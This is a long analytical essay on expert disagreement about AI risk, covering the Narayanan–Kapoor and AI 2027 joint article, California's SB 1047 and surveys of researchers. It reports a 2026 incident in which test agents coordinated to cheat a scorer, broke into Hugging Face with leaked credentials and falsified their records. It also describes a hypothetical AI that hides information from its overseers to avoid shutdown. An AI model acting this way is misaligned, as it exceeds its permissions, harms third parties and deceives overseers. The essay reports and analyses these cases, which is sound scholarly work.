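In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it depends on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. All five agreed that:

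1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
2. Strong AGI that companies built and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all.
3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities.
4. AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
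6. Nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems.
7. Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making.
8. AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and whistleblowers need better protection.
9. Governments need enough expertise of their own to follow what the industry is doing.
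10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The agreement on alignment was substantial. The five expected AI systems to remain misaligned on the current course, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They wanted people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it was. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence, in the original essay, that unreliable systems would fail earlier tests. If tests often miss misalignment, an unsafe system can pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say they had changed their minds on this, but they had at least given up much of the reassurance that the tests had provided.

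The five all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious.

They left several questions open:

- **Where strong AGI would come from.** Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would need a slow exchange with the real world. The AI 2027 authors see current models as forerunners of it.
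- **When it will arrive.** Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.
- **What automated AI research would do.** The AI 2027 authors expect an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data.
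- **Whether control will keep working.** Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can make up for imperfect alignment. The AI 2027 authors think those safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

The two sides also differ about handing important decisions to AI. The AI 2027 authors are more hopeful, and think it may make sense one day, once people have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

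### Why a joint article was possible

Two months before the joint article appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor had published a section on why it was hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and AI 2027. The article doesn't contradict this, because the two sides looked for predictions and policies that already followed from both views rather than for a compromise, and nobody had to give up a belief about superintelligence.

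The article grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future. "We were all quite surprised when the effort failed," the authors wrote. Carlini, who belonged to neither team, wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others. They rewrote it several times until everyone agreed that it stated their own views.

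Limiting the subject to the next few years helped a great deal, because the two sides differ most about what happens after that. Defining strong AGI also let them agree on conditional claims. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal, since they didn't expect it to happen. In Ruth and Omar's argument about bioweapons, Omar could similarly agree that a pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help would be terrible while still doubting that anyone could make one.

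The participants also knew and respected each other. Kokotajlo had debated both Kapoor and Narayanan, and Lifland had debated Kapoor. In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor called Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology "eerily accurate" and credited him with admitting that his predictions about its social effects had been largely wrong. Neither side thought the other was running a marketing campaign. Gebru, Bender and Hanna do suspect the safety movement of serving AI companies, and for anyone who suspects this, merely signing a joint article would be a concession.

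The agreement did not lead Narayanan and Kapoor to support stronger restrictions on AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which had appeared by June 2026, is their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. In it, they conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker can harm a hospital without having to reorganize it first. The risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They expected AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk of cyberattack.

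The danger they described throughout the essay was a person with bad intentions. Their remedy was resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They wanted governments to help weakly defended institutions find their own security flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They opposed trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, because the techniques for building it are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They also observed that automated tools had for years been better than people at finding software flaws, and that society had coped.

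### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a series of experiments to measure how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had accidentally given some of the agents impossible tasks. Many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

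"OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and by July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them and disqualify cheats. To learn how the scorer worked, they turned to Hugging Face, Margaret Mitchell's employer, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. One agent found working login details exposed on the internet. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which got into the company's servers on July 11.

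Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, which makes the incident hard to explain as a misunderstanding. They joined anyway because they expected the attack to help with the cheating and were inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained some small falsification. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human overseers.

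The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand complete records and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators reported that, apart from cuts noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so their account covers only part of what the agents did that month.

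The agents were cheating on a test, in large numbers and with some skill. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was a loss-of-control incident and a case of misalignment, not misuse. The investigation supports LeCun's complaint about badly built sandboxes, but it gives no sign that the agents were trying to stay within their limits, or that they were trying to gain power or freedom.

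### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on September 14, 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a position between two reactions to the break-in. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while most security practitioners thought companies had neglected basic precautions.

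Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with security practitioners that OpenAI had protected its systems inadequately and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They also accepted that the incidents were mainly about security. But they rejected the common view among practitioners that companies only had to apply what the industry had known for 30 years. Unlike a conventional program, a capable agent may look for ways around the limits on it. Controlling such agents is an unsolved problem, and they thought control would remain possible only if companies and governments invested in it.

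Narayanan and Kapoor conceded to the safety community that preventing loss-of-control incidents urgently required both technical work and new policy. They also credited it with keeping up the pressure on AI companies. But they thought researchers would do more good by spending an additional dollar on controlling agents than on aligning them.

They then listed errors in their earlier work. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing AI. This was a serious omission, because only a year before they had written that risks arise at deployment. The original essay had also relied on tests in harmless settings to stop unreliable systems before they could do damage. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test at the time, and the harm did not depend on a hospital or bank adopting them.

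Narayanan and Kapoor had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The AI Futures Project had warned them about this in 2025, after Elon Musk's company updated its Grok chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The group wrote that its critics were hoping for companies run by "risk-averse adults-in-the-room".

Their remaining error, they wrote, was underestimating how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness that Melanie Mitchell describes. An argument that progress will be slow can be right on average but wrong about one important skill. Hacking is a likely exception, since an agent can do it entirely through a computer and often gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt has worked. In their reply to Thompson, the pair had asked whether language models added enough to existing tools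 to justify extraordinary measures. By September they thought that agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that this called for urgent action.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position more than Ng did when he accepted that AI had created a real cybersecurity risk. Ng was still thinking of attackers who use AI, while Kapoor and Narayanan accepted a danger in which the agents themselves choose the attack, and treated it as a priority. On the four grades of agreement, they now accept that loss-of-control incidents happen and deserve urgent attention, and they share some remedies with people who fear extinction. They don't accept that the result is likely to be an existential catastrophe.

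### What they still deny

In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They think many safety researchers treat an uncontrolled agent as the source of an endless list of dangers, so that any loss of control looks like the start of a catastrophe. They would rather identify the particular ways an agent could do great harm and defend against each of them. Cyberattacks are an urgent case because agents can carry them out alone. They also want defenses against biological weapons and the dangers of military AI.

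With this approach, the same defenses often work against both people and machines. A hospital that patches its software is safer from both a criminal gang and an out-of-control AI agent, whatever their goals. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore apply the method they had proposed for misuse to loss of control, a danger they had largely left out, which may have made the change easier to accept.

The AI Futures Project's objection still applies if AI becomes much more capable than people. Defenders can protect only the routes they have thought of, and a superhuman system might find others. The group also pointed out that defensive AI does not help if it is misaligned too. The break-in gives this some support, since hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together against limits their operators had set. But those agents shared an interest in fooling the same scorer, and it is unclear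 whether agents with opposing jobs would cooperate.

Kapoor and Narayanan defend their optimism with what they call the continuity hypothesis. They expect dangerous behavior to appear in mild forms before severe ones, which would give society time to respond. They think the summer's incidents fit this hypothesis because the public learned about the agents while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small.

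The July incident fits that pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. People can count only discovered incidents, so an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record. Details of many other incidents involving OpenAI's agents surfaced only in September, including an attempt to upload malicious software to a public repository. The agents falsified their records clumsily, which is reassuring about those models but is little evidence about their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor had already overestimated company precautions once, and in September they left open whether the outcry would change how companies behave.

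Their policy preferences follow from this mixture of worry and confidence. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in controlling agents. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, which they see as a main way to curb the industry's habit of moving fast and repairing the damage later. Someone who expects extinction could support all of these measures but consider them far too weak.

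Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have changed their view more because of an incident than because of argument. In 2025 the AI Futures Project had told them that AI companies would be the fastest users of their own technology and might be careless with it. That September the pair still said that risks arise at deployment, and they revised the claim only after a real incident. The earlier debates may still have helped, because by November 2025 the two sides had agreed in writing that tests often miss misalignment and that people should treat every AI system with suspicion. But the main disagreement in their joint article remained after the break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities. The AI 2027 authors expect it to fail against superhuman systems, but the agents of July 2026 were not superhuman.

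## When agreement on risk met a law: the openness statement and California's SB 1047

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on a list of policies with people who expect an AI takeover, but no legislature was about to vote on that list. In 2024 California's legislature voted on SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. Researchers who shared many worries about misuse and corporate power were divided over the bill, partly because of a disagreement from 2023 about open-weight models.

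### The openness statement

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. LeCun, Ng and Narayanan were among the 1,821 people who signed it. At about the same time, President Biden issued an executive order on AI and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, according to Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023).

The signers had little else in common. Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, who study discrimination and accountability in AI, signed alongside Joelle Pineau of Meta and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Blake Richards, who led the Noema essay on the "illusion" of existential risk, signed too.

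The openness statement's signers conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but wrote that people can abuse closed models too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. For example, a university that can download a model can test whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names and publish the result without the company's permission. The signers called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight corporate control can prevent large-scale harm. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

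Their worry about concentrated power thus became a reason to oppose one of the main remedies for misuse. The statement is weaker on what happens after a mistake, since nobody can recall a published model, and it doesn't mention loss of control. The signers said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models. A person could therefore have signed and still wanted safety tests before release, but SB 1047 forced the signers to take a position on that.

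### What the bill covered

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its three sponsoring groups was the political affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence extinction statement. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that lawmakers passed that August, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

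Developers of these models had to guard against "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
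- other harms of comparable severity.

Much of this list is misuse. It would cover a gang that used a model's instructions to shut down a power grid, or a terrorist who used them to make a nerve agent. The item on limited oversight is the main one that covers loss of control, and even that item doesn't require the model to have aims of its own. A lawmaker who thought an AI takeover was absurd could still have voted for the bill as a way to stop terrorists.

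Ng still said the bill was based on science fiction. He accepted that people would misuse AI, but he doubted that a chatbot would help them much with a bioweapon, so he didn't think the harms on the list were likely enough to justify the rules.

Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that included tests. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. It also had to protect whistleblowers and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The developer had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general about any safety incident that raised the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting without any user's request.

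The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### Uses or models

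Ng's main objection was that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. In an essay for TIME, he returned to his comparison with electric motors, arguing that a motor's maker can't control whether it ends up in a blender or a guided bomb, so lawmakers should regulate the blender rather than the motor. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he supported this objection with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) suggested regulating the use of AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

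That approach works well when the user is an organization that a regulator can inspect. A hospital that misuses a diagnostic program can lose its license. Somebody making a nerve agent in a garage doesn't apply for a license, and is already breaking the law. Many governments therefore restrict sales of ammonium nitrate, which can be made into bombs, even though farmers use most of it as fertilizer. Ng could reply that a shop can check who is buying fertilizer, while the developer of an open model doesn't know who is using it. That is a real difference, but someone worried about misuse would see it as a reason to take more care before release.

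Rules about applications also don't cover harm that occurs before there is any application. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should cover how companies develop and test AI, because the models involved in that summer's incidents had not been released. They cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI experiments had gone wrong.

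SB 1047 would have partly done this. Its rules on security, shutdown and safety plans applied before training began, although its ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and testing. Nobody can say whether those rules would have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor have since admitted that they paid too little attention to risks during development. They haven't withdrawn their argument about misuse, the part Ng borrowed, but it no longer supports a general rule against regulating models.

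### Liability and the "kill switch"

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the deep learning boom, made the most influential case against the bill. In an article for Fortune, Li (2024) wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable, along with anyone who misused it. She argued that developers would become defensive because they could not predict every use.

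The bill that passed was milder than that. It required developers to take reasonable care, so a developer that had done so would not have broken the law just because a criminal misused its model. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that her account didn't match his understanding of the bill and that she had offered too little as an alternative.

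Ng made a better argument about liability in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. A company might take precautions that everyone considers reasonable today, and a jury might decide years later that they were unreasonable. Carmakers face the same uncertainty, but they have decades of court cases and technical standards to guide them.

Ng also complained that the bill was hard to follow, and its final text partly supports him. The bill was supposed to cover altered copies of a model, but its definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes a copy whose safeguards someone removed for a few hundred dollars, though the developer might still have been held responsible for harm that the original model had "materially enabled".

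Li's other main objection was to the shutdown requirement, which she called a kill switch. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might be deleted, and that students would lose access to models they needed to study. Bengio (2024) replied nine days later, in an article that Wiener's office had helped arrange. He pointed out that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, an exception written for open-source developers. A student's downloaded copy would therefore have kept working. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener said he valued open models, and amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

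The bill would still have made it harder to publish the most powerful models. Ng pointed out that there was no known way to stop people from fine-tuning an open model until it no longer refused dangerous requests. The bill required developers to test for risks from later modifications, so a company whose model could help make a weapon would probably have had to keep it closed. Bengio didn't deny this, and wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He gave the example of an open model whose developer could no longer stop people from using it to produce child pornography on a massive scale.

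The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 models derived from it. The alliance cited these figures to show how useful open models are, but Bengio could have used them to show how quickly a dangerous model would spread. The two sides agreed on most of the facts. Ng and LeCun thought a law that kept a powerful model closed would leave it in the hands of a few companies, while Bengio thought some models should stay closed until somebody had shown they were safe to publish.

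### What the amendments didn't settle

Bengio called the bill a "bare minimum". Hinton agreed, and the two joined Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter of support. Bengio argued that the $100 million threshold would spare startups, that the rules closely matched promises the leading companies had already made, and that a law would put careful and careless companies on an equal footing. He also wrote that corporations should not "grade their own homework", but the bill he praised relied on developers to assess their own risks. Its yearly audit partly addressed that problem.

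Wiener changed the bill several times. Ng acknowledged in TIME that some changes, including the removal of criminal penalties for perjury and the addition of the dollar thresholds, had made it "less bad". He had warned that industry could easily lobby the proposed five-member regulator, which could charge developers fees and change which fine-tuned models the rules covered. The final version had a nine-member board, with a seat for the open-source community and a ban on members holding a financial interest in companies it regulated.

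These changes addressed several specific complaints, but Ng still wanted the governor to veto the bill because he objected to regulating models at all. The argument had also become bitter. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that July, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

Li was most alarmed that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. The bill's supporters had invited this criticism. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis by quoting AI company employees who warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. But the bill addressed only catastrophes, so it offered nothing to people who cared mainly about inequality, even though the analysis had mentioned their concern. In the bill's defense, one law can't cover everything, and lawmakers sent the governor other AI bills that year.

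Gary Marcus supported the bill even though he, like Ng, finds extinction scenarios too vague, so opinions about extinction did not determine who backed it. The two also accept many of the same risks. But Marcus distrusts AI companies enough to want the government to supervise them, whereas Ng feared that supervision would crush their smaller competitors.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

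Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of their risk. A small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill did not account for whether a system was used for critical decisions. Its strict standards would apply even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

These objections would lead to different laws. If small models can be just as dangerous, the state should cover more developers, including the startups and universities that Li wanted to protect. If the danger depends on where people use AI, the state should regulate how hospitals and banks use it, which would do little to stop a terrorist. Size is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the size of its model before training starts, when nobody can test what the model will do.

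Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and thanked LeCun, Li and several investors for helping to defeat the bill. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". Both men were talking about concentrated power, but Ng thought the law would have strengthened the largest companies by holding back open competitors, while Wiener thought the veto left those companies without supervision.

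### Was it regulatory capture?

Ng argued that some companies with closed models had "lobbied intensely" for rules that would hurt open-source rivals. If SB 1047 was one of those rules, we would expect the largest closed-model companies to have supported it and its costs to fall mostly on their competitors.

Most of the large companies opposed SB 1047, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic wrote to Newsom, after amendments it had asked for, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. a16z, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, told Wiener that the bill had drawn concerns from "nearly every major developer and investor" in AI. Such broad concern is hard to reconcile with a claim quoted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a list of opponents from the industry group Chamber of Progress, that the bill was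 "a play for regulatory capture".

A law can help big companies even if they oppose it, because compliance costs are a greater burden on small ones. If paperwork and audits cost $2 million per model, they add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.2 percent to that of a $1 billion model. SB 1047 would have limited this effect, because developers that spent less than its thresholds would have paid nothing. Ng's worry about lobbying is harder to dismiss, since companies might have gained influence over the board years after the bill passed. Nobody can check whether they would have, because California never created the board.

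The opponents had interests too. Meta published open models, a16z invested in startups, and Ng runs a venture fund. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's startup had raised $230 million and that Newsom had chosen her to lead a group to propose new safeguards. Ng pointed out in *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a prominent backer of the bill also had a conflict of interest. Because both sides had interests, the text of the bill is better evidence of who would have gained than anyone's motives are.

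### A narrower law

In September 2025, after a group of experts that Li helped lead recommended more transparency, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements for yearly audits and a shutdown capability, and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which was much less contentious than SB 1047.

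SB 53 is more explicit about loss of control than SB 1047 was, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. People seem to have disagreed more about the remedy than about the list of dangers. Ng had called for more transparency just after the 2024 veto, as Gebru and Bender had in 2023. But publishing a safety plan is a small burden, so a person who thinks loss of control is a fantasy can easily accept a law that requires one.

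European law combines the two kinds of risk in a similar way. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the EU's AI Act lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation along with loss of control and models that copy themselves. The Act's obligations already apply, though Ng still calls extinction from AI science fiction.

For people who expect very powerful AI soon, a transparency law may also come too slowly. Dario Amodei has argued that disclosure should come first and give lawmakers the evidence for stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even SB 53, while Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two.

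### Washington in late 2026

By September 2026 Congress was discussing much stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The kill switch that Li had attacked was also under discussion again. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports one for models that "go rogue". Hashim and Irwin also thought the main Senate bill was far from a deal.

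The Senate negotiations offer more evidence of regulatory capture than California did. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was the most supportive company in the negotiations. One national law would free it from having to follow different rules in different states. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were taking business from them. Masnick (2026) reports that when Nvidia organized a letter defending open-weight models that July, OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they were missing, and Anthropic did not sign. But a power to block unsafe models would threaten OpenAI at least as much as its rivals.

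Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, suggests a different kind of capture. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry", and Anthropic promised to revise the bill. These advocates fear that the labs will write rules too light for themselves. Ng and LeCun also distrust the labs' influence over the law, but they fear rules too heavy for the labs' competitors, so they would loosen a bill that the advocates would tighten.

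Amodei tried again in November, asking for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the response outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that earlier that month LeCun had attacked Amodei's motives and compared his position on open models to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic.

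LeCun's other remarks that autumn would fit some of these proposals better than his attacks on Amodei suggest. He said AI's safety depends on proper standards, as 박 reports, and blamed companies for break-ins that better sandboxes would have prevented. Forlini notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If companies can prevent such incidents and fail to, a legal duty of care is an ordinary remedy. A law limited to that duty could make OpenAI pay for an insecure sandbox without stopping anyone from publishing a model.

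## Studies that tried to change skeptics' minds

Several research teams have tested whether people change their minds about AI risk after a private interview, a short reading or two months of paid discussion. Changing one's mind is easier in these conditions than it was in the public debate over SB 1047, when a vote was approaching and money was at stake. The participants were mostly ordinary researchers and forecasters, who had less of a public position to defend than Ng or LeCun.

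### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading machine learning conferences. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates emailed them without an introduction, paid them, and talked to each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation asked about AI's benefits and risks without mentioning AI safety, so people who were already worried had no special reason to accept. But few people replied, and Gates suspected that those who did were friendlier than most.

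Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. Gates illustrated the second with an AI chief executive that needs people to approve its plans. Its plans fail when people shut it down, so it sends them a one-page memo that leaves out anything likely to worry them. It does this because staying in charge helps it do its job, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

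Fifty-five researchers called the first argument valid at some point in the interview, and 55 called the second valid. These figures overstate support for the arguments because they include anyone who ever agreed. Fifteen of the people who accepted the second argument also called it invalid at another point.

Researchers who rejected the first argument often said that the field would solve such problems in the normal course of work, that tests would catch faults before release, or that alignment didn't have to be perfect. Some pointed out that people are misaligned with each other too. The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would design a goal with that flaw and that people or other AI systems would be keeping watch. LeCun also relies on good design when he proposes hard-wired guardrails, and Narayanan and Kapoor relied on tests in their original essay.

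Seventeen researchers said they were more worried about misuse than about misaligned AI. Gates didn't argue from that concern to loss of control, so the interviews can't show whether doing so would have worked better.

During the interview, Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41 percent) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so a follow-up about five months later is better evidence. Of the 82 people who answered it, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new in their work.

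Those are large effects for an hour's conversation, but the follow-up didn't ask in which direction people's beliefs had changed, so someone who became surer that the danger was imaginary could have answered yes. Among people who had called the first argument valid, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the others. None of the 13 researchers who had expressed interest in working on alignment reported doing anything new. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes trying to predict which conversations would have lasting effects and finding the analysis too messy to publish in full.

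Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed. But ChatGPT can't have caused the changes, because OpenAI released it that November, after the follow-up.

### Readings that researchers liked

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns then gave eight introductions to AI safety, which included written arguments and recorded talks, to about 28 machine learning researchers. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for authors from their own field, and they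 disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Steinhardt's posts may have been rated highly because they contain little to disagree with. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the study pointed out that the posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. The ratings may also reflect the authors' reputations, since the researchers who rated the pieces could see who had written each one. Gates's own talk came second, and its readers knew that Gates was running the study.

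One commenter saw an advantage in starting with uncontroversial material, because people may keep thinking about an argument that fits what they already believe and be more receptive to the case for existential risk a few months later. An extension argument relies on much the same hope. Another commenter was alarmed at the idea of choosing arguments because they persuade people rather than because they are true. Gates and Burns didn't measure whether any of the readings changed the researchers' minds, so their study doesn't show whether starting with uncontroversial material works.

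### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Severin Field did measure that in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a wider survey of what AI experts know and believe. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses.

Of these respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern. Respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind, because neither statement mentions a cause. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

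The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with each of five statements from the survey, and each professional group's average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
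| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements also went together, in a cluster he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People with the first cluster of beliefs tended to want general AI sooner, and those with the second were more likely to work in AI safety.

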